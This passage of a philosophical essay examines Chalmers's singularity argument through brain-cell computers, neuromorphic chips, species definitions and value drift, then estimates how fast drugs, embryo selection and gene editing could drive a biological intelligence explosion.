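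A physicist disputes part of this picture in OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"). He points out that different machines round numbers differently, so copies of a model don't compute in exactly the same way, and that chatbots don't learn from their users in real time, since their weights normally stay fixed between versions. Both points are correct, but the advantage remains, because the stored weights are identical even if two machines round differently, and developers do combine what many copies learn during training.

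Imperfect copying could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation would be 10% more capable than the last if it inherited everything its predecessor had learned. With perfect copying, a hundredfold rise in capability takes 49 generations. If only 95% of the predecessor's ability survives the transfer, the net gain falls to 4.5% (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045), and the same rise takes 105 generations. If 90% survives, each generation is 1% less capable than its predecessor.

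Mortal systems can still make progress. Every human brain is mortal in Hinton's sense, yet human knowledge has grown for centuries because people write things down and teach. Engineers could also copy the *design* of a mortal device exactly, losing only what that particular device had learned. An explosion among such devices would depend on whether each generation could be taught quickly enough.

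### Neurons that play Pong

Living neurons on a chip are the clearest example of a system that is artificial, mortal and not an ordinary computer. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, which connects these neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The researchers, several of them from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, took neurons from mouse embryos or grew them from human stem cells, then placed them on an array of electrodes. Each dish held about 800,000 cells, according to Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*.

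Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the neurons through the location and rate of their pulses. The system also recorded activity in two "motor" regions. Activity in one moved the paddle up, and activity in the other moved it down. When the paddle hit the ball, every electrode delivered the same short burst of pulses. When the paddle missed, the neurons received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

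None of this is an obvious reward. Kagan and colleagues relied on the free energy principle, which holds that self-organising systems act to make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, the neurons should settle into patterns of activity that avoid misses.

The main experiment compared 239 sessions of mouse or human neurons with 160 control sessions. Some controls used dishes without cells, some used neurons that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and some used random noise from a computer. The researchers measured the average number of hits in a row during the first five minutes of each session and during the remaining fifteen. Only the neurons that received information about the ball improved. Human neurons started worse than the dishes without cells and finished slightly ahead of the mouse neurons.

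A second experiment of 486 sessions tested whether the feedback mattered. In one condition, silence replaced the unpredictable stimulation after a miss. In another, the ball bounced after a miss and play continued. Neurons with the full feedback improved significantly during a session, but those in the other two conditions did not.

The controls make it hard to explain the result by chance or by more paddle movement alone. But the neurons' performance did not rise significantly from day to day over three days of testing, so the result shows little sign of gains accumulating. Cultures also varied, and those whose activity was too lopsided between the two motor regions did no better than the controls. Nobody can fix such a culture by copying a working one onto it, as a programmer could with software.

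The paper's title started a dispute. Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with thirty signatories, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) challenged the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) answered that they had used "sentience" in a modest, technical sense, much as their theory uses "surprise" and "belief". They noted that intelligence has at least 71 definitions and proposed that papers include glossaries.

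The claim is modest on their definition, since a thermostat that learns a household's habits might qualify. But most readers take "sentient" to mean able to feel, which the experiment did not test, so the critics had good reason to object. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, in a comment for the Science Media Centre (2022), called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". Kagan himself told Scientific American that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness. A singularity depends on what a system can do, and in this experiment the neurons moved a paddle towards a ball.

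### The CL1 and brain organoids

Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a successor to DishBrain, in 2025. According to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026), it has 59 electrodes, and the first shipments totalled 115 units. RTVI's *«Подлинный сдвиг»* ("A genuine shift") reports that technicians feed the cells every three days and a mixer supplies carbon dioxide, oxygen and nitrogen, but the neurons still last no more than six months. Press reports disagree on whether a unit holds 200,000 neurons or 800,000. Even the lower figure means about 3,400 neurons per electrode, so the user can observe and influence individual cells only very indirectly.

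The number of machines is growing. A rack of 20 units started work at the National University of Singapore in August 2026, and a site in Melbourne runs 120, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026). In November, *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the machines' maker had linked 15 units into a system named HIVE, in which separate groups of neurons work on different parts of a problem. Early experiments suggest that HIVE could beat conventional AI at certain tasks, but this needs independent testing.

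Cortical Labs advertises the CL1 as needing minimal energy and training data. Nexithon Technologies found no published benchmark for the energy claim, and the available power figures suggest that the computer is not yet efficient, even though neurons themselves use little energy. TechSpot gives 850 to 1,000 watts for a rack of 30 units, or about 28 to 33 watts each. A single unit therefore uses more power than an entire human brain, which has at least 100,000 times as many neurons. Most of the unit's power presumably goes to the electronics and life support, so larger cultures might use less power per neuron.

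A group at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln is trying a different way of using the neurons, called reservoir computing, according to Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*. The neurons turn incoming signals into complicated patterns, and the researchers train only an outer layer that interprets them. This cut the time to train a CL1 to play Mario Kart from days to minutes. Much of what the system learns is then in the outer layer, which anyone can copy if it is ordinary software. But the copy would be of little use with another dish of neurons, which would produce different patterns.

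Brain organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of tissue grown from stem cells, come closer to the structure of a brain. *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) describes an experiment in which forebrain organoids about a millimetre wide processed touch signals from Braille characters. Accuracy reached 83% when the researchers combined several organoids. Growing one large organoid instead is difficult because, without blood vessels, oxygen reaches only the outer layers and the cells at the centre die.

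Engineers can improve a system built from living neurons by adding electrodes, keeping the cells alive longer or linking more units, but they cannot make the cells fire a million times faster. No one has shown that a dish of neurons can help design a better one, which an intelligence explosion would require.

### Neuromorphic and analog chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's organisation in silicon. They keep memory close to the artificial neurons that use it, and the neurons send signals only when needed. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, runs a million such neurons on about 70 milliwatts. In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, which runs more than two billion artificial neurons on about 2,000 watts. That is roughly a microwatt per neuron, some 4,000 times the brain's figure, although the artificial neurons are far simpler than living ones.

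TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi are both digital chips, so engineers can copy a network from one chip to another, and neither is mortal in Hinton's sense. This weakens the idea that saving energy always means giving up exact copies. *Is the mind a program?* puts the possible advantage of neuromorphic computers over ordinary processors as high as 10,000 times. Some of that advantage comes from more specialized hardware, which does fewer things well.

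Analog chips go further by using the physics of their components to do arithmetic. A voltage across a component produces a current equal to the voltage multiplied by the component's conductance, so the chip multiplies by letting current flow. Currents that meet in a wire add up. This avoids most of the movement of numbers in and out of memory, but small differences between devices again affect the results. Developers can correct for some of these differences, though the corrections use more energy or reduce accuracy.

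The leading AI models of 2026 still train on ordinary digital chips. One reason, according to Hinton, is that backpropagation, the usual training method, needs an accurate model of the network to work out how much each weight contributed to an error. In 2023, he knew of no method for analog hardware that scaled nearly as well. A new learning method could change this, so digital chips lead partly because of the state of research, not only because of the materials.

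### Thagard's argument from energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks that energy counts against substrate independence itself. In outline, he argues that:

1. Real information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material that supplies and uses it.
3. So information processing depends on the material, and substrate independence is false.

Thagard's best example comes from evolution. The brain accounts for about 2% of the body's weight and 20% of its energy use, so bigger brains need more food. He follows Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Richard Wrangham, who credit cooking with the rapid growth of the human brain about 1.5 million years ago, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less chewing and digestion. On this account, a shortage of energy held intelligence back until cooking, a technology outside the brain, made more energy available.

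He also rejects the usual appeal to Turing machines. Showing that two machines can compute the same functions leaves out the time and energy that real machines always need. Nobody could build a useful neural network out of toilet paper, for example, and an animal that took too long to recognise a predator would not survive, however good its answer.

Functionalists hold that something is a thought because of the role it plays in relation to the senses, behaviour and other mental states. They can accept both of Thagard's premises. Flight also depends on energy, which a bird gets from fat and an airliner gets from kerosene, but both fly. If speed matters to the role, functionalists can include it in the description. This excludes a computer made of toilet paper but not one made of silicon, which is faster than neurons. Thagard admits that "depends on" may not carry over from one premise to the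 next, and he does not conclude that AI is impossible. He shows that some materials are much worse than others for the same task, which refutes the claim that all materials allow equal improvement but does not rule out intelligence in silicon.

A more ambitious version of the argument holds that pursuing energy is part of intelligence. *questioning computationalism* describes Daniel Dennett's suggestion that neurons have to compete for their food, and that this competition may be essential to intelligence. The essay first responds that a program can simulate competition, as genetic algorithms have done for decades, though its author came to take the idea more seriously. If simulated competition lacks something that real hunger provides, the difference should appear in what the systems can do. Yet language models have learned to write, program and prove theorems without their parts having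 to compete for energy. Whether real hunger matters for consciousness is a separate question.

A limit on one material would stop the whole sequence of improving systems only if every generation had to use that material, and Chalmers's argument doesn't require that. People with 20-watt brains built computers that outperform them at many tasks, and those computers now help to design new chips. An intelligence explosion might start in biological brains and continue in other materials beyond the limits of neurons.

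## Do enhanced humans count as more than human?

If an intelligence explosion began in human brains, the people involved could, in one sense, never become more intelligent than humans. AI+ must be more intelligent than the most intelligent human. An enhanced woman who outthinks everyone else alive is herself the most intelligent human, so she can never meet that requirement. Chalmers addresses this puzzle with two stipulations, one about the baseline for human intelligence and one about which systems count as artificial.

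### A fixed baseline

Chalmers requires an AI+ system to be more intelligent than any present-day human. Later improvements in people do not raise this threshold.

IQ tests show how a moving baseline can hide a real change. Average performance has risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), but test publishers periodically reset the scale to keep the average at 100. Someone who scores 100 today would score well above 100 on her grandparents' scale.

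In the symposium, the economist Robin Hanson argued that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because the Flynn effect and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that three IQ points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years. At best, he thought, these trends would lead to "AI+ levels of human intelligence" within centuries, not to AI++. The quoted phrase makes sense only if the human baseline stays fixed. It also uses AI+ to describe the intelligence level of people with nothing artificial about them.

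It is less clear whether the baseline describes people with or without their tools. Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark argued in 1998 that a device outside the head can be part of a person's mind. If so, the baseline may already include computers and search engines. A fair comparison would give both sides the same tools or none.

### What counts as artificial

The second stipulation counts a system as artificial if its cognitive system has non-biological parts, where "biological" means roughly "based on DNA". A memory implant would make someone artificial, but a pacemaker would not, because it is not part of the cognitive system.

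If a gene-edited woman, an upload, and a woman with a brain implant were each more intelligent than any human today, the upload and the woman with the implant would both be AI+. The gene-edited woman would not, because all her parts are biological. Chalmers writes that "at least" the systems with non-biological parts count as artificial, so other systems might count too, but he gives no rule that would include her.

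An enhanced human could still be part of an intelligence explosion. If she discovered a better edit for the next generation, and its members discovered an even better one, each generation of intelligent systems would be creating a more intelligent one, as Chalmers's 2012 definition requires. The version of his argument that replaces intelligence with the capacities G and H also covers her, since G assigns a number to any cognitive system.

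Taken literally, the stipulation would count a person of average intelligence as AI even if her implant only helped her remember names, because she would be artificial and at human level. The equivalence premise, that AI will exist before long, would then be very easy to satisfy. But the extension premise would lose its support, because she would owe nearly all her intelligence to ordinary reproduction, which Chalmers doubts is an extendible method. Presumably he had more substantial implants in mind.

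### When would a lineage stop being *Homo sapiens*?

Whether enhanced people would still be biologically human depends on what a species is. Biologists have offered more than twenty definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*. Three approaches matter most here.

- *Interbreeding*: a species is a group of organisms that can breed with one another and produce fertile offspring.
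- *Ancestry*: a species is a line of descent, whatever its members are like.
- *Shared traits*: the members of a species have enough characteristics in common.

On the interbreeding view, a gene-edited woman is human as long as she belongs to a population that can breed with unedited people, however much the edits raised her intelligence. Dumsday (2017), in *Transhumanism, Theological Anthropology, and Modern Biological Taxonomy*, imagines engineers producing a class of people who look like everyone else but can have fertile children only with one another. They would be a new species even if they were no more intelligent than their parents.

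According to Gyngell (2012), in *Enhancing the Species*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar expects radical enhancement to divide the species because enhanced and unenhanced people would have such different interests that neither group would see the other as possible mates. *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature* considers a separate superhuman species highly unlikely, because keeping the groups apart would require strict control of reproduction. History favours the second view. Dumsday points out that people on remote islands remained *Homo sapiens* after thousands of years of isolation, and a social barrier would probably allow more interbreeding than an ocean.

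Most taxonomists support the ancestry view, treating descent as at least necessary for belonging to a species. An animal on Mars that was identical to a cat would not be a cat, because it would not descend from cats. A person likewise cannot change species during her life, because replacing her limbs or rewriting her genes does not change her ancestry. The woman with the implant therefore stays human, and so does the gene-edited woman, although the gene-edited woman's descendants might eventually form a separate line.

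Uploads are harder to classify. Dumsday regards them as beyond biology, and says that *Homo sapiens* would cease to exist if everyone uploaded. An upload may descend from a human in some sense, but not by reproduction. If uploads multiplied by copying themselves, they would not count as a new species on the interbreeding view either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view excludes all asexual organisms from forming species.

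One version of the shared-traits view holds that a species has a cluster of typical traits, none of them essential. Having four legs is typical of dogs, for example, but not required. The woman with the implant has nearly all the typical human traits. An upload might have the language, memories and sense of humour but none of the anatomy, so it is unclear whether it would count as human on this view.

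In *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, Oderberg (2014) follows Aristotle in defining a human as a rational animal, and counts every rational animal as human. He includes even uploads, because he thinks an upload would need some kind of body to perceive and act, and that this body would have the basic features of an animal's.

| View of species | Gene-edited woman | Woman with an implant | Upload |
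|---|---|---|---|
| Interbreeding | Human, unless her group can no longer breed with others | Human | Not human |
| Ancestry | Human, though her descendants may form a new line | Human | Outside biology, according to Dumsday |
| Cluster of traits | Human, unless many typical traits change | Human | Unclear |
| Rational animal | Human | Human | Human |

Oderberg objects to classifying organisms by ancestry because chemists classify hydrogen by its structure and behaviour, not by how it arose after the Big Bang. The comparison is weak, because hydrogen atoms inherit nothing from earlier hydrogen atoms. A trait can spread through a species by natural selection only if parents pass it on, so biologists have a reason to care about descent that chemists lack.

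The views also differ on when a whole lineage would stop being human, for example if everyone edited their children for a thousand years. On the interbreeding view, as Gyngell applies it, today's species dies out once nobody alive could have bred with people of today. On the ancestry view, the same species may still exist, however much its members have changed, provided the line has not split. For Oderberg, the descendants are human as long as they are rational animals. Even a view that implies an end gives no exact date, since new species usually form gradually.

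Oderberg concludes that an embodied superhuman species is impossible. Enhancement can only give people more of what they already have, and in his view "no difference of degree could ever change the species". This conclusion is compatible with a singularity, which requires only a difference of degree. A woman whose intelligence exceeded Einstein's by as much as his exceeded a mouse's would still be human by Oderberg's definition, but her intelligence would be at the level of AI++.

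### Species and bodily form in the argument

None of Chalmers's premises mentions a species or a body. The measures G and H apply to cognitive systems in general, and the argument starts with people only because people are making it.

Oderberg imagines Glog, a rational alien with three heads full of liquid hydrogen, twelve tentacles and a spherical clay body. He counts Glog as human because it reasons, but most taxonomists would not, because it shares no ancestors with us. The argument for a singularity is the same either way. If G is self-amplifying relative to Glog, it will explode among Glog's successors unless a defeater prevents it. Glog even counts as artificial by Chalmers's rough criterion, although nobody built it, because clay and liquid hydrogen are not based on DNA. It would therefore be AI+ if it were more intelligent than any human of today.

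A system's body can still affect what it can do. A dolphin with the mind of a great engineer would have no hands to build with and could not make fire underwater to smelt metal. It would have little ability to create intelligent systems unless it could direct someone else's hands. Other non-humanoid beings might not share this practical handicap, and a body with twelve tentacles could even be an advantage.

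### Altering oneself

In Chalmers's argument, each system creates another. People who edit their children's genes fit this pattern, but an adult who improves her own brain creates no separate successor.

The simplest solution is to treat her successive stages as the sequence. Let P₀ be a woman before any enhancement, and P₁, P₂ and so on the same woman after each round of changes. G(P*ₙ*) is her ability at stage *n*, and G′(P*ₙ*) is the highest ability to which she can raise herself in the next round. Suppose that the first round multiplies her ability by δ, which is greater than 1, and that every gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in G′. The same steps as before then give

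G(P*ₙ*) ≥ δ*ⁿ* G(P₀).

The derivation holds whether P₁ and P₂ are the same individual or two different ones. If the changes were so great that P₅ was no longer the person who began, she would be a successor in the ordinary sense.

Chalmers seems to accept this. He says that a system able to improve itself would reach superintelligence by the same mechanism as one that designs further systems. He excludes natural selection from what he means by "creation" because it is too indirect, but a person who deliberately rebuilds her own memory is acting directly.

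The induction fails if others design her improvements without her help. Suppose a company sells her a better implant every year. Her intelligence rises, but each gain depends on the company's engineers and would be just as large if she had learned nothing from the last one. G then no longer tracks G′, and even if she became superintelligent, her own intelligence would not have exploded. One could count her and the engineers as a single system, but for the induction to hold, the whole group would then have to become better at improving itself.

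Self-alteration is also riskier than building a successor, because a failure can destroy the designer. Suppose each round has a 2% chance of ruining her mind. If every successful round adds 10% to her ability, a hundredfold rise takes 49 rounds, and her chance of surviving them all is 0.98⁴⁹, or about 37%. If the risk is 5% a round, her chance is about 8%. A large population could absorb such losses and learn from them, and an upload could try each change on a copy first, but a single person with one brain could do neither. She would also have to keep thinking throughout, so every intermediate design would have to be a working brain. This rules out some large changes that a designer could make when starting from scratch.

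On the other hand, she keeps much of what she has learned, whereas Hinton's mortal devices have to teach their successors. She also does not have to wait for a child to grow up. At one round a year, the 49 rounds would take her from age 30 to 79. She may also be more willing to continue. One defeater Chalmers mentions is that AI+ systems might realise that creating successors is not in their interests. Someone who improves herself creates no rival, though she may fear what she will become.

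### Inheriting human values

Human origin may matter more to how an intelligence explosion turns out than to whether it happens. Chalmers expects enhanced people and brain emulations to have the same basic values as the humans they came from. Those values are imperfect, but people understand their imperfections. An AI designed from scratch might care about scientific progress and be indifferent to human survival. His first maxim for handling a singularity is therefore to create human-based AI first, if possible.

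It is reasonable to expect a person's values to survive small changes. A person who takes a drug to improve her memory will probably love the same people afterwards. Large changes make this much less certain, and Chalmers himself says that nothing guarantees that values will last all the way to AI++. In a crisis, for example, a system might have to create a powerful successor too quickly to get the successor's values right.

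Shared basic values do not guarantee shared aims, either. Chalmers says, for example, that self-preservation could lead emulations to value emulations more highly than other people. Enhanced people could likewise come to favour their own kind without any change in their basic values. If only a few people were enhanced, their values would gain power, rather than those of humanity as a whole.

The brain may also have no separate store of values that an engineer could leave unchanged. In what Chalmers calls a Humean design, after David Hume, a system's goals are independent of its reasoning, so its reasoning could improve while its goals stayed the same. Chalmers notes that it is not obvious that humans have such a design. There is some evidence that human motivation is not neatly separate from other functions. Certain drugs that doctors prescribe to improve movement in Parkinson's disease make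 some patients gamble compulsively.

If some values are more rational than others, as Immanuel Kant thought, a person's values might change for a different reason. A sufficiently intelligent person might reject her old values because she had come to see them as irrational. Her new values might be better, but they would not come from her old ones. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view over Kant's but is not certain.

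Gyngell reports a related doubt from Agar, who holds that experiences properly valued by one species may have no value for another. Hearing Bach, falling in love and laughing with friends all depend partly on people's present abilities, and might mean little to someone with a very different mind. Critics answer that human experiences are objectively better than a chimpanzee's, so a further change could be another improvement. They may be right, but a chimpanzee that became human would be unlikely to keep its old values.

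Small losses would add up over many rounds. If a value has a 99% chance of surviving each round, it has about a 61% chance of surviving 49 rounds. If a person has ten such values and each is lost or kept independently, the chance that all ten survive is less than 1%. She could try to restore lost values after each round, but only if she still thought losing them was bad.

Biological classification is therefore a poor guide to whose values would last. An unmodified upload might still care about everything the person it was copied from cared about, even if it didn't count as *Homo sapiens*. Gene edits that changed what a child found rewarding could leave her caring about very few of those things, even if she were fully human by every definition.

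## Could biological enhancement start an intelligence explosion?

A biological intelligence explosion would begin when people used drugs, embryo selection or gene editing to raise their own intelligence or their children's. Some of the enhanced people would study the biology of intelligence. If they were better at this than their predecessors, they could find new enhancements, and whoever received those could find better ones still. Chalmers accepts that such a loop could produce a series of ever more intelligent systems, but he suspects enhancement that keeps a biological core will be at best the first stage of an explosion.

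### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

The philosopher David Pearce makes the fullest case for the loop in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012). He calls people "organic robots" and their DNA "source code". His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Adults will become able to edit the genes in their own cells, at first one at a time and later hundreds at once.
2. Some edits will improve the abilities that people use to find and make further edits.
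3. Software will let people simulate a change first, so they can reject many bad changes without trying them.
4. Only a small fraction of people will need to master the genetics, because the rest can use easy tools.
5. So enhancement will grow exponentially, almost unnoticed at first and then explosively.

Pearce's argument depends on adults enhancing themselves. He expects parents to choose and edit their children's genes as well, but he thinks those gains would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years" to accumulate, and he does not count that as a singularity. He also imagines adults growing new neurons from stem cells and reshaping their skulls to make room for them.

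Pearce's main example suggests how hard this would be. Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that helps the brain learn. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person with the same edit could add a version of another gene, SCN9A, that dulls pain. That edit might need a third to correct it, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly. A hundred edits form 4,950 pairs, and any pair might cause a problem that neither edit causes alone.

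Pearce admits that proper trials would take decades, and he expects enthusiasts to experiment on themselves without official approval. That would save time, but they would struggle to tell what worked. When one person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the scores differ by 8 points on average, according to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. So a lone experimenter could not detect a real gain of 3 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need to compare about 400 edited people with 400 others.

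Accurate simulations could replace some of these trials. But better software would make the loop depend less on enhanced brains. If a program found every new edit, unenhanced people could use the program just as well, and human intelligence would no longer drive its own growth. Pearce welcomes a partnership in which people and AI improve each other. He doubts that digital machines could take over completely, because he thinks that they are not conscious and that some kinds of intelligence require consciousness. He acknowledges that his account of consciousness, which relies on quantum effects in the brain, is not a mainstream view.

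### Drugs

Pearce gives drugs only a supporting role, because their effects wear off and do not accumulate. Existing drugs also improve healthy people's cognition only slightly. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined the results of earlier experiments and found an overall improvement of 0.12 standard deviations for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate (Ritalin). On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, gains of that size would be about 2 and 3 points.

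Food supplements might raise intelligence as much. *SRG 4*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports that the independent researcher Gwern Branwen would not be surprised if creatine gave normal people 3 extra IQ points. This was a guess, and even if it is right, doubling the dose would not add another 3 points.

Even a tiny gain could be valuable if enough people shared it. Bostrom imagined a safe, cheap drug that improved all-round mental performance by 1%. Nobody would notice the difference in one person, but if ten million scientists took the drug, research would benefit about as much as from 100,000 extra scientists. For an intelligence explosion, those scientists would still have to find a drug that added another 1%, and then another. At that rate, a hundredfold rise in performance would take 463 drugs, and each would have to add to the effects of all the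 earlier ones.

### Selecting embryos

Chalmers doubts that ordinary reproduction is an extendible method, and a simple calculation supports him. If genes account for about half of the differences in IQ, two parents who both score 145 will have children who score about 122.5 on average. Part of the parents' exceptional scores comes from circumstances and luck, which they do not pass on. The most intelligent couples therefore tend to have children who are less intelligent than they are, whereas an intelligence explosion requires each generation to be more intelligent than the last.

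Embryo selection relies on genetic differences between siblings. A clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A program adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score, and the parents choose the embryo with the best score.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their work, they simulated ten million couples, assuming that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos had a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten gave a child 11.5 more IQ points, on average, than choosing at random.

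How close a clinic could come to this depends on how well the score predicts IQ. Let *R*² be the share of the differences in IQ that the score predicts across a population. About half of the genetic variation in a population also exists between siblings, so the expected gain is

*c* × 15 × √(*R*²/2),

where *c* is the average height of the best of the embryos above the mean, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

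| Share of IQ differences predicted | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |
| 33% | 7.1 points | 9.4 points | 15.3 points |
| 13.5% | 4.5 points | 6.0 points | 9.8 points |
| 3.4% | 2.3 points | 3.0 points | 4.9 points |

The top row reproduces the 2014 estimate, so that estimate assumes a score that predicts half of all differences in IQ. Real scores are much weaker. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis with figures from 2016 and 2017, took 33% as the most that the usual genetic markers could predict, which limits the gain to 9 points from ten embryos. The best score of 2016 would have gained about 3 points. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) put the average gain with the technology of the time at about 2.5 points. It also tested the method on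 height in large families with adult children, and in most of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest. The more recent simulation in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives 6 points from ten embryos, which is still less than the typical difference between two tests of the same person.

Even these figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. Many patients have only about five embryos, and some embryos fail to survive freezing, implant or reach birth. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* allowed for such losses in two groups of real patients and estimated gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points with the 2016 score. Scores also partly reflect the advantages that children of educated parents enjoy. Siblings share those advantages, so a score usually predicts differences between embryos of the same couple less well than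 differences between strangers.

In 2025 the American firms Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began offering parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence. A reader commented in Aporia, an online magazine, that Herasight's calculator shows a gain of about 7 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos, if that embryo implants. By the formula above, the company's score would have to predict about 18% of the variation in IQ. This is a company's estimate reported secondhand, and nobody can yet check it against adults who were selected this way, because the first baby chosen by a combined score for several traits was born in mid-2020.

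In the United States, no federal law prevents parents from choosing an embryo for its predicted IQ, while British clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions that the regulator has approved. Parents may also care more about other things than IQ. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly discusses why most parents do not simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, and the trade-offs between intelligence and health.

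A small rise in average IQ can multiply the number of people with very high IQs. About one person in 32,000 has an IQ above 160. If every child gained 11.5 points and the spread stayed the same, about one in 1,600 would. With a gain of 2.5 points, it would be about one in 16,000. A society with twenty times as many exceptional scientists might change a great deal, but most people have children without IVF, so the real effect would be far smaller. In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, reproduced in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), Shulman and Bostrom expected "significant impacts, but likely not drastic ones" from embryo selection alone over fifty years.

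### Repeated selection with lab-grown eggs and sperm

Shulman and Bostrom saw much greater potential in doing the selection several times before anyone is born. Shulman first described this method, iterated embryo selection, in 2009. It has four steps:

1. Test a number of embryos and choose the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which would mature within six months.
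3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

If every round added 11.5 points, ten rounds would add 115 points in about five years. With a score that added only 6 points a round, ten rounds would add 60. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection reduces genetic variation, and once every embryo has the better version of a gene, selecting for it adds nothing. The score would also become less reliable, because it uses genetic markers that often sit close to the variants that affect the trait, and repeated genetic shuffling would separate the markers from those variants.

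Crossing the descendants of a few embryos causes inbreeding, which brings harmful recessive genes together. Shulman and Bostrom suggest starting with many donors or using some of the selection to remove those genes. With many donors, the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, so fewer parents might want them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a guess of $1 million to $100 million for the cost of the first optimised embryos, which their makers could spread across many families.

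Nobody can do the second step yet. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle seems to be making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers have bred healthy mice from lab-grown eggs, but human cells have proved much more difficult. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made 82 human eggs by a different method, moving the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. About 9% of them grew into early embryos after fertilisation, and these had abnormal chromosomes.

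Researchers have other reasons to solve this problem, such as helping infertile people have children. *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* quotes an abstract by Robert Sparrow, who calls repeated breeding in the laboratory "in vitro eugenics" and says it might be used to study inherited disorders. Laboratories could therefore develop most of the technique without anyone trying to raise intelligence.

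### Editing genes

Selection is limited to variants that the donors already have, while editing could add any variant. In Nautilus, the physicist Stephen Hsu argued that superintelligent humans are possible because thousands of genes each have a small effect on intelligence.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 10,000 places in the genome each have a better and a worse version, both equally common, and every place matters equally. The number of better versions a person has is then like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, with an average of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √10,000/2, or 50. A genome with all 10,000 better versions would be 100 standard deviations above the average. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, one genetic standard deviation is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points, so this genome would add more than 1,000 points.

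The result assumes that effects measured among ordinary people would still add up in a genome unlike any that has existed, so it should not be taken as a forecast. Selective breeding gives this assumption some support, because it can take a trait far outside its original range. At eight weeks old, a 2005 commercial strain of chicken weighed more than four times as much as a 1957 strain raised the same way. But fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, and selecting every variant in one direction could cause comparable problems in a brain.

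Editing is also slow because each change adds little. In the same simplified genome, each better version adds 10.6/50, or about 0.2 points. Ten edits would add about 2 points, and matching Shulman and Bostrom's estimate for one round of selection would take 54. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* notes that editing did not scale beyond a few changes, and that each edit could damage the cell. Editing requires knowing which variant causes an effect, whereas selection can use any marker that predicts it. Writing a whole genome from scratch would avoid the limit on edits, but the same analysis put the cost at about a billion dollars.

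In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene edit designed for him alone, which corrected one letter of DNA in his liver cells. Pearce's fastest route to an explosion, editing adults' genes, relies on the least developed method. It would need hundreds of changes in billions of brain cells, which are much harder to reach than liver cells. The changes might also do little in adults, because many of the genes that affect intelligence have much of their effect before birth or in childhood.

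Editing embryos would avoid these two difficulties, but most countries with rules on it forbid pregnancies with edited embryos. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Since the end of 2015, American spending laws have barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of the procedure. In 2025 several scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium, while new companies raised money to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease.

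### How long would the loop take?

A gain of 10% per generation compounds to a hundredfold gain after 49 generations. How long this would take depends on how soon each generation can improve the next.

| Method | Gain per cycle | Length of cycle | Time for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced children grow up and improve their own children | 10% | 25 years | 1,225 years |
| Ten rounds of laboratory selection, after which the children grow up | 159% | 30 years | 150 years |
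| Adults enhance themselves | 10% | 1 year | 49 years |
| Laboratory selection without a break | 10% | 6 months | 24.5 years |

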